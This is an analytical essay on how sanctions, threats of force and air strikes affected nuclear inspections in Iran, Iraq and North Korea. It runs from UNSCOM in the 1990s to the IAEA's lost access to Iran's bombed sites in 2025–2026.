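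The legal dispute has had large practical effects because snapback removed the veto only from the decision to restore sanctions. The committee that supervises the sanctions works by consensus, so a single objection can stop it from listing a new company or even agreeing an agenda. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, reported in its *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) that the committee had no chair and that Russia and China had rejected the candidates for the panel of experts. Renewing the panel's mandate also required an ordinary resolution, and Russia and China vetoed one in September 2026 that eleven members supported, according to Nichols (2026), *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. By October the United States was proposing a new monitoring body, according to Massoud (2026), *US pushes for new UN multilateral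 body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

Governments that accept the snapback can still cite it as the legal basis for their own sanctions, while those that reject it trade with Iran as they like. A VOA editorial presenting American policy accuses Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by buying Iranian missiles and delivering attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026. A working sanctions committee could at least have investigated these accusations.

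Snapback also affected inspections. On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on how to resume cooperation, which Iran had suspended after the June bombing. When sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend the Cairo agreement. In October Araghchi told the UN that Iran would no longer implement any of its remaining commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran International reported. Inspectors had already lost access to the bombed sites before the sanctions returned, but the sanctions ended Iran's most recent promise to let them back, though nobody can know whether Iran would have kept it.

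### Where the sanctions stand in late 2026

For two weeks in the summer of 2026, the United States again traded sanctions relief for inspections. It had been at war with Iran since February, and on 14 June the two governments signed a memorandum that ended the fighting and allowed 60 days for negotiations. On 22 June the Treasury licensed sales of Iranian oil for 60 days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked the licence to Iran's promises to reopen the Strait of Hormuz to shipping and admit IAEA inspectors (quoted in DeCamp, 2026, *US Treasury Department Issues Waiver for Iranian Oil Sales Amid Switzerland Talks*).

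Under the 2015 deal, Iran received its main relief only after inspectors verified that it had taken the agreed steps. This time it received relief in exchange for a promise, which made the relief easier to withdraw. The Treasury revoked the licence from 7 July and gave buyers ten days to wind up their deals, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Revokes Iran Oil License* (2026). Inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites by September.

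Even a lasting agreement would have been hard to carry out in full. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that the economic relief Iran wanted depended partly on a deeply divided Security Council. The United States can lift its own sanctions, but a resolution ending the UN sanctions would need Russia and China to vote for it or abstain, and both say those sanctions are no longer in force. Diplomats could presumably find wording that all sides would accept.

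On 24 August the United States began a sanctions campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. The State Department's announcement, reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *State Department Press Release and Fact Sheet* (2026), opens with Iranian attacks on American forces, weapons procurement, cyber intrusions and oil sales that fund terrorism. The same day the Treasury suspended standing permissions for some academic exchanges, conferences, sporting events and personal money transfers (OFAC, *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses*, 2026). A government sanctioned for so many reasons will find it hard to tell how much relief it would get for admitting inspectors.

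The Treasury said on 20 November that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since the campaign began, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Iranian "Oil Trustees" Accused of Pocketing Regime Oil Revenue* (2026). If that is right, the pressure is far heavier than in 2013. But the US Navy is also blockading Iran, so the figure is weak evidence of what sanctions alone can do.

So far the pressure has not brought the inspectors back. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran said in early November that contacts with the United States were continuing.

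### Did sanctions bring Iran to terms?

Supporters of sanctions point to the timing of the earlier deal. For six years under mild sanctions, Iran refused to suspend enrichment, but it accepted limits within about two years of losing half its oil exports. American and Iranian officials first met secretly in Oman in July 2012, the month the European embargo took effect and almost a year before Rouhani's election, so his election cannot fully explain why Iran accepted limits.

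Others say that the main change was in the Western position. Until 2013 Western governments demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which Iran considered its right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the Oman talks the Obama administration signalled that it could accept a small, closely watched enrichment programme. That sharply reduced V in the inequality, because Iran would have to give up most of its centrifuges but not its claim to a right to enrich. Iran had also proposed limits in March 2005, before any UN sanctions, in a plan that would have started with about 3,000 centrifuges. Britain, France and Germany rejected that plan, but accepted 5,060 centrifuges ten years later, after a great deal of economic damage to Iran.

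Comparing the 2015 deal with Iran's 2005 offer is a little unfair to the 2015 negotiators, who obtained much closer monitoring and a very small uranium stockpile. Iran had hardly any centrifuges running in 2005, and offering not to build machines is easier than agreeing to dismantle them. Sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to make the harder concession in 2015.

After 2018 the United States cut Iran's oil exports much further than it had in 2013, but instead of allowing some enrichment, it demanded that all enrichment end. Iran enriched more. This is good evidence that pressure alone was not enough. It doesn't cleanly test the effect of the concession, because the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal had also given Iran less reason to trust American promises. Iranian leaders had just watched one president cancel what another had signed. A contributor to an ISSF roundtable of historians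 and political scientists thought the episode showed how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by a president of the other party.

Western governments never tried accepting some enrichment without first imposing heavy sanctions, so the evidence that sanctions alone were not enough to produce an agreement is stronger than the evidence that they were necessary. Most likely, sanctions made Iran's leaders want an agreement, and the concession on enrichment made one possible. That concession was in dispute again by September 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, the United States was insisting that Iran give up enrichment, while Iran was insisting that any deal recognise it.

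Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has focused on whether promises of sanctions relief are credible. While the 2015 deal was in force, many banks stayed away from Iran because they feared the American sanctions that remained for other reasons. Miller (2019) recommended government export credits and clearer legal rules, so that a state that complies benefits quickly. He also suggested lifting some non-nuclear sanctions if nuclear restraint required it. That is politically difficult because it rewards a government for nuclear restraint while it continues other conduct that the sanctioning state opposes.

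### The states that never started

Iran may also be a misleading case for judging sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. The threat became credible when Congress passed laws in that period cutting off aid to states acquiring the means to make a bomb.

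The threat of sanctions produces a selection effect. Leaders whose countries depend on American trade and protection expect the penalty and don't pursue nuclear weapons, so they never face sanctions. Those who go ahead mostly have little to lose. Suppose that 20 governments are tempted and the threat deters 15 of them. The other five start programmes and come under sanctions, and one gives up. An observer who looks only at the sanctions imposed sees one success in five, although the policy worked in 16 of 20 cases.

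Iran fits the pattern. After breaking with the United States in 1979, it had little American trade or protection left to lose, and it was already building Natanz when the Security Council first imposed sanctions. Reviewers in the ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book found his evidence on sanctions convincing.

Governments deterred by the threat of sanctions are hard to count. One that considered a bomb and dropped the idea for fear of sanctions may leave no record, and looks the same from outside as one that never wanted a bomb. In the same decades, more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suppliers tightened their export rules, which could also explain some of the restraint. Some of the governments that never started a programme would have refrained without any threat, and if most would have, sanctions deterred far fewer than it appears. His argument is still a good reason not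 to judge the threat of sanctions by its record in Iran, where it came after the programme had begun and the government had already learned to live without American trade.

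## Threats of force to gain access in Iraq and North Korea

Military threats are a quicker form of pressure than sanctions. In the 1990s, the United States threatened to bomb Iraq and considered bombing North Korea when those countries shut inspectors out. Saddam Hussein backed down many times, but the United States later overthrew him anyway. North Korea never opened the sites that inspectors had asked to see, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

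A coercive inspection is one a government allows because it believes refusal would bring an attack. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002), a collection of papers by former inspectors, officers and scholars, proposed a system of such inspections. Jessica Mathews, then the think tank's president, wanted a UN-authorised military force to back the inspectors, and the regime overthrown if it obstructed them. In return, the United States would promise not to invade while inspections were working. Mathews warned that Iraq would have no reason to comply unless it believed this promise. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion in general needs both a believable threat and a believable assurance.

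### A cease-fire with conditions

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms that ended the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km and everything connected with making nuclear weapons. It had to declare what it held within 15 days. The resolution assigned the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and the nuclear programme to the IAEA.

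Iraq could easily believe the threat behind these terms, because a coalition had just defeated it and a breach could end the cease-fire. The assurance that sanctions would end if Iraq complied was weaker. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming, so any permanent member could keep the ban in place with a veto, whatever the inspectors reported. Under the snapback procedure in the 2015 Iran deal, a permanent member could use its veto to bring back sanctions that had already been lifted.

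### Stand-offs over access

Iraq began obstructing the inspectors within weeks. The table gives five early confrontations from the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work.

| Date | What Iraq did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying enrichment equipment | Inspectors later had the equipment seized and destroyed |
| September 1991 | Kept a team in a car park for four days to stop it leaving with nuclear documents | Iraq let the team go after the Council's president threatened enforcement |
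| July 1992 | Refused entry to the Agriculture Ministry | Inspectors got in about three weeks later and found signs that items had gone |
| January 1993 | Barred UNSCOM's own aircraft | France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq allowed the flights |
| June–July 1993 | Refused cameras at two missile test stands | Iraq accepted them after the Council warned of serious consequences |

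Threats worked fairly well when the demand was specific, such as letting an aircraft land, and everyone could see whether Iraq had met it. They were less useful against delay, since three weeks is enough time to remove documents. They also could not make Iraq disclose secrets that nobody had asked about.

Two former inspectors who wrote for the Carnegie Endowment give different reasons for Iraq's cooperation. Terence Taylor thinks it depended on unity in the Security Council and on Iraq's belief that substantial force might be used. Garry Dillon, who led the IAEA's team in Iraq, suggests that cooperation improved after the car park episode because the captured documents had made further denial pointless. Both could be right about September 1991, when the threat of force got the documents out, which then exposed the programme.

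### What the inspectors destroyed, and what Iraq destroyed first

By March 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory (UNSCOM 1998). According to Dillon, the IAEA supervised the demolition of more than 50,000 square metres of nuclear factory space and removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from Iraq. In October 1997 it reported no sign that Iraq could still produce a significant amount of such material. The IAEA's team did this on no more than $3 million a year, plus logistical help from UNSCOM and inspectors borrowed from the agency's safeguards department. No air raid has destroyed so much of a nuclear weapons programme, but the inspectors could do this only because Iraq had lost a war.

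The inspectors also had to account for weapons that Iraq had destroyed on its own. In 1991 Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept back another 85, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had kept weapons back, but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. This was largely true, but Iraq had also destroyed many of the records that could have proved it.

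In *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly reconstructs Iraqi leaders' reasoning from recordings of Saddam's meetings that American forces captured in 2003. He finds that the leaders expected a short inspection. They decided to admit only what inspectors already knew about and get rid of the rest, so that their false declaration would become true. They feared that further admissions would embarrass the countries defending Iraq at the UN and give the United States a pretext to attack.

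In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq quickly handed over boxes of hidden files, which it claimed to have found on his chicken farm. In a 2004 review that Pauly quotes, the CIA judged that this had been "a genuine attempt to come clean" and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, Western analysts drew the opposite conclusion, because the files showed how much Iraq had managed to hide.

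A confession can reduce trust even if it is complete. Suppose observers thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq was still hiding weapons, and that a large cache of secret files was three times as likely to turn up if it was than if it wasn't. Finding the files would raise their estimate to 75%. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes in *Cheater's Dilemma* how this trapped Iraq, because further revelations made an end to sanctions unlikely and continued denial also kept them in place.

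Saddam also had less and less reason to expect relief from sanctions. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek a change of government in Baghdad. Dillon writes that such statements "shattered" Iraq's motivation to cooperate. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

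### Desert Fox and the end of UNSCOM

Iraq halted inspections on 5 August 1998 and routine monitoring on 31 October. On 14 November it promised full cooperation in order to stop air strikes that President Clinton had already ordered, Inter Press Service reported. He called them off, and the inspectors went back.

A month later the two inspectorates reported to the Security Council. The IAEA said it had received the cooperation it needed, but UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, said his inspectors had not. Iraq replied that he had picked out five incidents from 300 inspection activities, according to the United Nations' *Iraq Contends International Law Flouted* (1998). Counting incidents is a poor way to judge cooperation, since a state with one secret would need to block only a few visits. Butler also complained that UNSCOM had asked for 12 sets of documents and received one, which did not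 seem to contain what it wanted, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official Iraq Inquiry.

The United States and Britain ordered the attack on 13 December, two days before the reports arrived, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*. They began Operation Desert Fox on 16 December without waiting for the Council to discuss the reports. Over 70 hours they struck about 100 sites, many of them connected with Saddam's security forces and palaces. The Pentagon left out suspected chemical and biological weapons factories, some of which were in buildings also used for civilian work, to avoid killing civilians.

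UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors just before the bombing that December, though many people later believed that Saddam had thrown them out. It did so on the Clinton administration's instructions, according to EBSCO's *Iraq Disarmament Crisis Climaxes in Air Strikes*. Saddam had stopped cooperating earlier in the year, and he refused to let the inspectors return. His deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said that sanctions had been enough and that having inspectors as well "had been too much". The November threat had gained a month of inspections, but carrying it out left the UN without its inspectors for almost four years. The IAEA resumed a yearly check of the declared uranium at Tuwaitha, but it could not look for anything undeclared.

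In January 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for Desert Fox. The reports gave Iraq another argument against inspectors. The administration confirmed part of them, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. At UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages. It passed UNSCOM what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

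A second, more damaging report came in March, when the Washington Post said that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. According to Springer in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the operation reportedly took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and was unrelated to banned weapons. A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in efforts to remove Saddam.

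UNSCOM could hardly have done its work without intelligence. The organisations that guarded Iraq's secrets also guarded Saddam, so an honest search for hidden weapons would have revealed how he protected himself. He had good reason to fear that search even if he had no weapons left. The American operations made this fear more reasonable, and they confirmed what Iraq had been saying since at least October 1997, when it demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave.

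In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and offered to suspend sanctions 120 days after inspectors certified that Iraq was cooperating. Saddam refused, and the Washington Institute treats this as evidence against the theory that he only needed a believable promise of relief. The objection is fair, but Saddam may have been content to wait while smuggling and oil sales weakened the sanctions, as the institute also suggests. He may also have doubted the offer, because it came a year after the United States had bombed his palaces and made his removal its official policy.

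### Inspectors return under threat of invasion

In September 2002, while the Bush administration was openly discussing an invasion, Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors. On 8 November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. It gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm, opened every site to immediate inspection, including Saddam's palaces, and warned of "serious consequences". Inspections resumed on 27 November.

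Cirincione, Mathews and colleagues wrote that the resolution and American policy embodied the core of Carnegie's proposal. They contained the threat of force, but not the American promise that Mathews had called critical, which was not to invade while inspections were working.

The threat of force gained inspectors access to Iraq. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out about 730 inspections at more than 400 sites. Its head, Hans Blix, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and witnesses. Pauly admits that his theory does not explain Iraq's cooperation, because Iraqi leaders seem to have thought war likely whatever they did. The inequality in the first section suggests that Iraq had much less to lose from inspection once its weapons were gone, so even a faint hope of avoiding war could make inspection worth accepting.

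The inspectors found very little. UNMOVIC found some empty chemical warheads and a small quantity of a chemical used to make mustard gas. It also judged that the al-Samoud missile exceeded the permitted range by about 30 km, and Iraq began destroying its stock. According to the Commonwealth Institute, UNMOVIC had overseen the destruction of about 65 missiles by the time it had to leave. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Blix said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months rather than weeks or years.

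The United States was unwilling to wait months. It had moved tens of thousands of troops to the region to make the threat believable, and the Pentagon warned that they could not stay ready for battle through the summer heat. The build-up had helped get inspectors into Iraq's palaces, but it also gave Bush a reason to attack before they finished. In his final ultimatum, Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. According to Pauly, Bush had privately said that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

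### Why Iraq did not prove that it had disarmed

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had no stockpiles in 2003. The group found only a few old chemical shells. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

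The simplest explanation for Iraq's failure to prove its innocence is that it no longer could. Iraq said that in 1991 it had destroyed and buried 157 bombs of a type built for biological agents. In early 2003 it dug for them while inspectors watched. Together with an earlier UNSCOM dig, this accounted for 128, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The other 29 may have been fragments in the ground, but a suspicious government could count them as hidden weapons.

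Many writers have argued instead that Saddam deliberately kept people guessing. A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that he wanted to deter Iran and potential rebels at home. The Iraq Survey Group also emphasised Iran, and Saddam later told his American interrogator that he had feared looking weak to it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Iraq's public declaration in December 2002 that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Pauly found no new support for this explanation in the captured records. In a recorded 1998 meeting, Saddam assured his colleagues that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw".

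Fear inside the Iraqi government also hindered inspections. Braut-Hegghammer argues that in 2002 and 2003 Iraqi leaders worried that admitting past lies would strengthen the case for war, and struggled to make subordinates cooperate with the inspectors. After a decade of orders to conceal things, officials might well have doubted that an order to be open was sincere. In a lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) added that by late 1991 inspectors and the main Council members had come to see Iraq as a habitual cheat, and that Iraq could do little to change their view.

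The wish to deter Iran may have influenced Saddam in the early 1990s, but it explains little about the final months before the invasion, when he opened his palaces to inspectors. By then the missing records and his reputation for lying mattered more. Even better evidence that he had disarmed might not have kept him in power, since Bush had told senators in March 2002, long before the inspectors returned, that he was going to remove him.

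### North Korea and the danger to Seoul

North Korea's dispute with inspectors began with a lie in 1992, when it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Samples suggested that it had done so several times and might therefore have more. American satellite photographs showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that seemed to hold waste from the work. In February 1993 the IAEA, then under Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of both.

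North Korea said the sites were ordinary military facilities and that the IAEA was acting on intelligence from its enemy. On 12 March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, after the United States offered assurances against the use of force. The agency still did not get its special inspection.

The crisis reached a critical point in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor. It would not let inspectors set aside the rods that could have shown how much plutonium it had made in earlier years. The full load of rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, and American intelligence thought North Korea might already have separated enough for one or two.

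Defense Secretary William Perry ordered a plan for an air strike on Yongbyon. He and his advisers were confident that the strike would destroy the plants there but thought it could start a war. Seoul lies about 50 km from the border, and North Korea had thousands of guns and rocket launchers nearby, many able to reach the city or its suburbs. American commanders told Clinton that the first three months of a war might kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops, and that many civilians would also die. A strike might also have missed any plutonium North Korea had already hidden.

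Clinton decided to seek UN sanctions and send reinforcements. Even this was dangerous, since North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. In mid-June, as Clinton and his advisers were discussing the reinforcements, former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to report that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had said he would freeze the nuclear programme and let the inspectors stay.

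### The Agreed Framework and the first test

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant, stopped building two larger reactors and allowed the IAEA to monitor the freeze. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and arranged for an international consortium to build two reactors less suited to making bomb material. It also promised a formal assurance that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

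The IAEA's original demand was largely postponed. North Korea did not have to satisfy the agency about its past plutonium production until much of the first new reactor was complete, but it had to do so before the key nuclear parts arrived. The consortium never completed that much of the reactor.

Critics called the deal a reward for breaking the rules, and it did give North Korea more than Iraq ever received for complying. But the freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. The reactor could produce about 6 kg of plutonium a year, so the freeze prevented nearly 50 kg, or six significant quantities, from being made. It also kept North Korea from separating the plutonium in the 8,000 rods, and the two larger reactors could have made far more. How much of this the threat of force achieved is unclear. Perry believed the military preparations had helped, but Kim may have wanted a bargain with the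 United States from the start.

North Korea cheated by seeking equipment to enrich uranium, which it could do away from the cameras at Yongbyon. American officials confronted it in October 2002, and the fuel shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. During those weeks, UN inspectors were searching Iraq without finding a weapons programme. The United States invaded Iraq in March and held talks with North Korea in April.

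Besides its ability to retaliate, North Korea had a border with China, which did not want a war there, while Iraq had invaded a neighbour and was already under binding disarmament orders. But the danger to Seoul had been decisive in 1994, and it was no smaller in 2003. That April, North Korea's foreign ministry said the Iraq war showed that disarming through inspections led to war instead of preventing it. The ministry was justifying a decision North Korea had already made, but Iraq's experience gave it a strong argument. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

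## Strikes on an inspected programme in Iran, 2025 and 2026

The United States had threatened force against Iraq and North Korea to try to get inspectors into places that were closed to them. In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iranian plants that inspectors were already visiting. Inspectors were in the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, but they have not been back to either since the bombing began on 13 June. The Osirak reactor was also under safeguards when it was bombed, but it had never run. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed and nearly ten tonnes of enriched uranium, so we can learn much more from its case about how bombing affects inspection.

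### Two days in June 2025

On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance for failing, since 2019, to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The dispute mainly concerned old work at sites Iran had never reported, not the declared enrichment plants, where inspectors were still checking the cascades and the uranium.

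Iran responded the same day by telling the IAEA that it would install faster centrifuges at Fordow and intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. It said inspectors could examine the plant's design papers on site. The agency asked to visit the next day, and Iran agreed. Iran had stopped applying the rule on early notice of new facilities in 2021, so outsiders did not know how far work on the plant had got. Inspectors might have found out during the visit, but the agency cancelled it after Israel began bombing on the morning of 13 June, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

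Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps months. Three months earlier, the head of American intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one. Even by Netanyahu's account, Iran did not yet have a weapon, so the Israeli attack was preventive. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June.

### What the bombs hit

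The war lasted until 24 June and killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. The United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The table gives the IAEA's assessments of the main sites, based on commercial satellite images.

| Site | What it did | Inspectors' last visit | Damage in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow | Enriched uranium to as much as 60% | 10 June 2025 | Probably very significant |
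| Natanz, main plant | Enriched uranium up to 5% | 27 May 2025 | Extensive, with signs of direct hits on the underground halls |
| Natanz, pilot plant | Enriched uranium to as much as 60% | 11 June 2025 | Upper part destroyed, underground part extensively damaged |
| Isfahan, conversion plant | Processed uranium, including into metal | 21 May 2025 | Damaged, including the area for making metal |
| Khondab reactor, near Arak | Unfinished | 14 May 2025 | Hit |
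| Isfahan, new enrichment plant | Unknown | None | Unknown |

The attackers also hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that had made or tested centrifuge parts. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials later said the damage had stopped enrichment altogether. It also says the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived.

Iran had a chance to move some of the material. On the first day of the war, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to the IAEA that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Director General Rafael Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material. Iran has declared no transfers and has not reported what happened to the material in the bombed plants.

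### Ten bombs' worth of uranium

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the war began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this themselves, so less than 2% of the figure rested on estimates. At 60%, the stock holds

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

and since 25 kg is one significant quantity, that makes between ten and eleven. To bring it to weapons grade, a plant would have to remove only the last 4 kg of the roughly 992 kg of uranium-238 that it must strip from each tonne of natural uranium.

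Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. By early December 2026 they had missed about 17 monthly checks. The conversion time for uranium in this form is one to three weeks if the state has everything else ready. Iran may well not have been ready, particularly after losing the metal-making area at Isfahan, but the agency can no longer say how much of the uranium is still there.

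The war was only one cause of the break in continuity of knowledge. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production after February 2021, when Iran stopped the extra monitoring under the 2015 deal. In June 2022 Iran had the agency's cameras and other equipment for that monitoring removed. The agency has said it will not be able to restore that part of the record, so Iran could have had centrifuges in storage that no inspector had counted. The agency kept track of the uranium until the war.

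### Eight months of partial access

The agency, with Iran's agreement, stopped inspections when the bombing started. By the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors nevertheless returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August. On 20 November, the day the Board adopted a new resolution, Iran formally ended the agreement on resuming inspections that had been reached in Cairo in September.

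The IAEA's February 2026 report listed 13 declared facilities that the bombing had not affected, and said that Iran had let inspectors into 12 of them at least once since June 2025. The other was a power plant in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. Iran allowed no inspections at the bombed sites. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025, but that has been true only since the second war began.

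Iran's officials may have kept inspectors away from the bombed sites because they feared another attack, or because the most valuable material was there and its unknown condition gave them something to bargain with. Either motive would produce the same pattern. In satellite images, the agency also saw regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. On 6 February 2026 it asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels and the new enrichment plant had both been attacked, and that normal safeguards were "untenable".

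A few days earlier, Iran had written that removing the threats against it would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi answered that a state could not make its legal obligations depend on that. He was probably right about the law, but he had no power to remove the threats.

### The second war

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the parties planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and mainly struck commanders, missiles, air defences and airfields. Iran retaliated across the region, and its targets included commercial data centres.

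For the second time in nine months, an attack had come just before a planned round of talks. The attackers could argue that the talks were getting nowhere. Still, an Iranian official deciding whether negotiation offered any protection now had two recent examples suggesting that it did not.

The 2026 strikes did much less visible damage to the nuclear sites than the 2025 strikes. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, and severe damage to a heavy water plant. But the war ended the access that inspectors had slowly regained at the undamaged sites. Since then they have entered only Bushehr, on 1–3 June and 12–15 September. The Bushehr reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5% and is among the least worrying sites in Iran's programme.

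Under the official text of a ceasefire memorandum in June, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, according to Small Wars Journal's *Trust, Then Verify Later* (2026). Inspectors would have had to measure the uranium first, which would also have shown how much was left. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reported that President Trump still seemed to want the diluted material sent abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. Fighting resumed on 8 July, before the two sides had settled this.

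### Who is keeping the inspectors out?

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the American president to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also said it was firmly committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allowed.

Iran also objected when the US military offered, on 6 November, a reward of up to $20 million and "possible relocation" for information about the programme's facilities, equipment and "associated personnel", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Slams US's 'Repugnant' $20Mn Reward for Nuclear Info* (2026). The request for information about personnel was bound to alarm people who worked in the programme, because Israel had killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Iran argued that the United States, as a member of the Board, would learn what inspectors found and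 might use it for further attacks.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement on 19 November, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, they said Grossi had repeatedly made clear that there was no current technical reason why inspectors could not enter the bombed sites. In September they had acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections but said the agency was ready to return at short notice, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

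The absence of technical obstacles answers only part of Iran's case. Rubble and contamination need not stop an inspector, but the site could still be bombed again, and one of the four governments making the argument was at war with Iran. Iran's fear of revealing information is also partly reasonable. Foreign governments know where Fordow and Natanz are, but they would learn from an inspection what had survived there and whether the uranium was still accessible. The agency's confidential report of 13 November reached two news agencies on the day it went to member states. Inspectors' detailed findings are better protected than these summaries, but the leak is unlikely to reassure Iranian security officials.

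Iran's legal argument is weaker. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the Board that safe access had become "materially impossible". He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which let a state suspend a treaty if unforeseen events prevent it from carrying out its obligations or radically change the circumstances. International courts have read both articles narrowly. Najafi also said Iran had not suspended its obligations, although its parliament had passed a law suspending cooperation.

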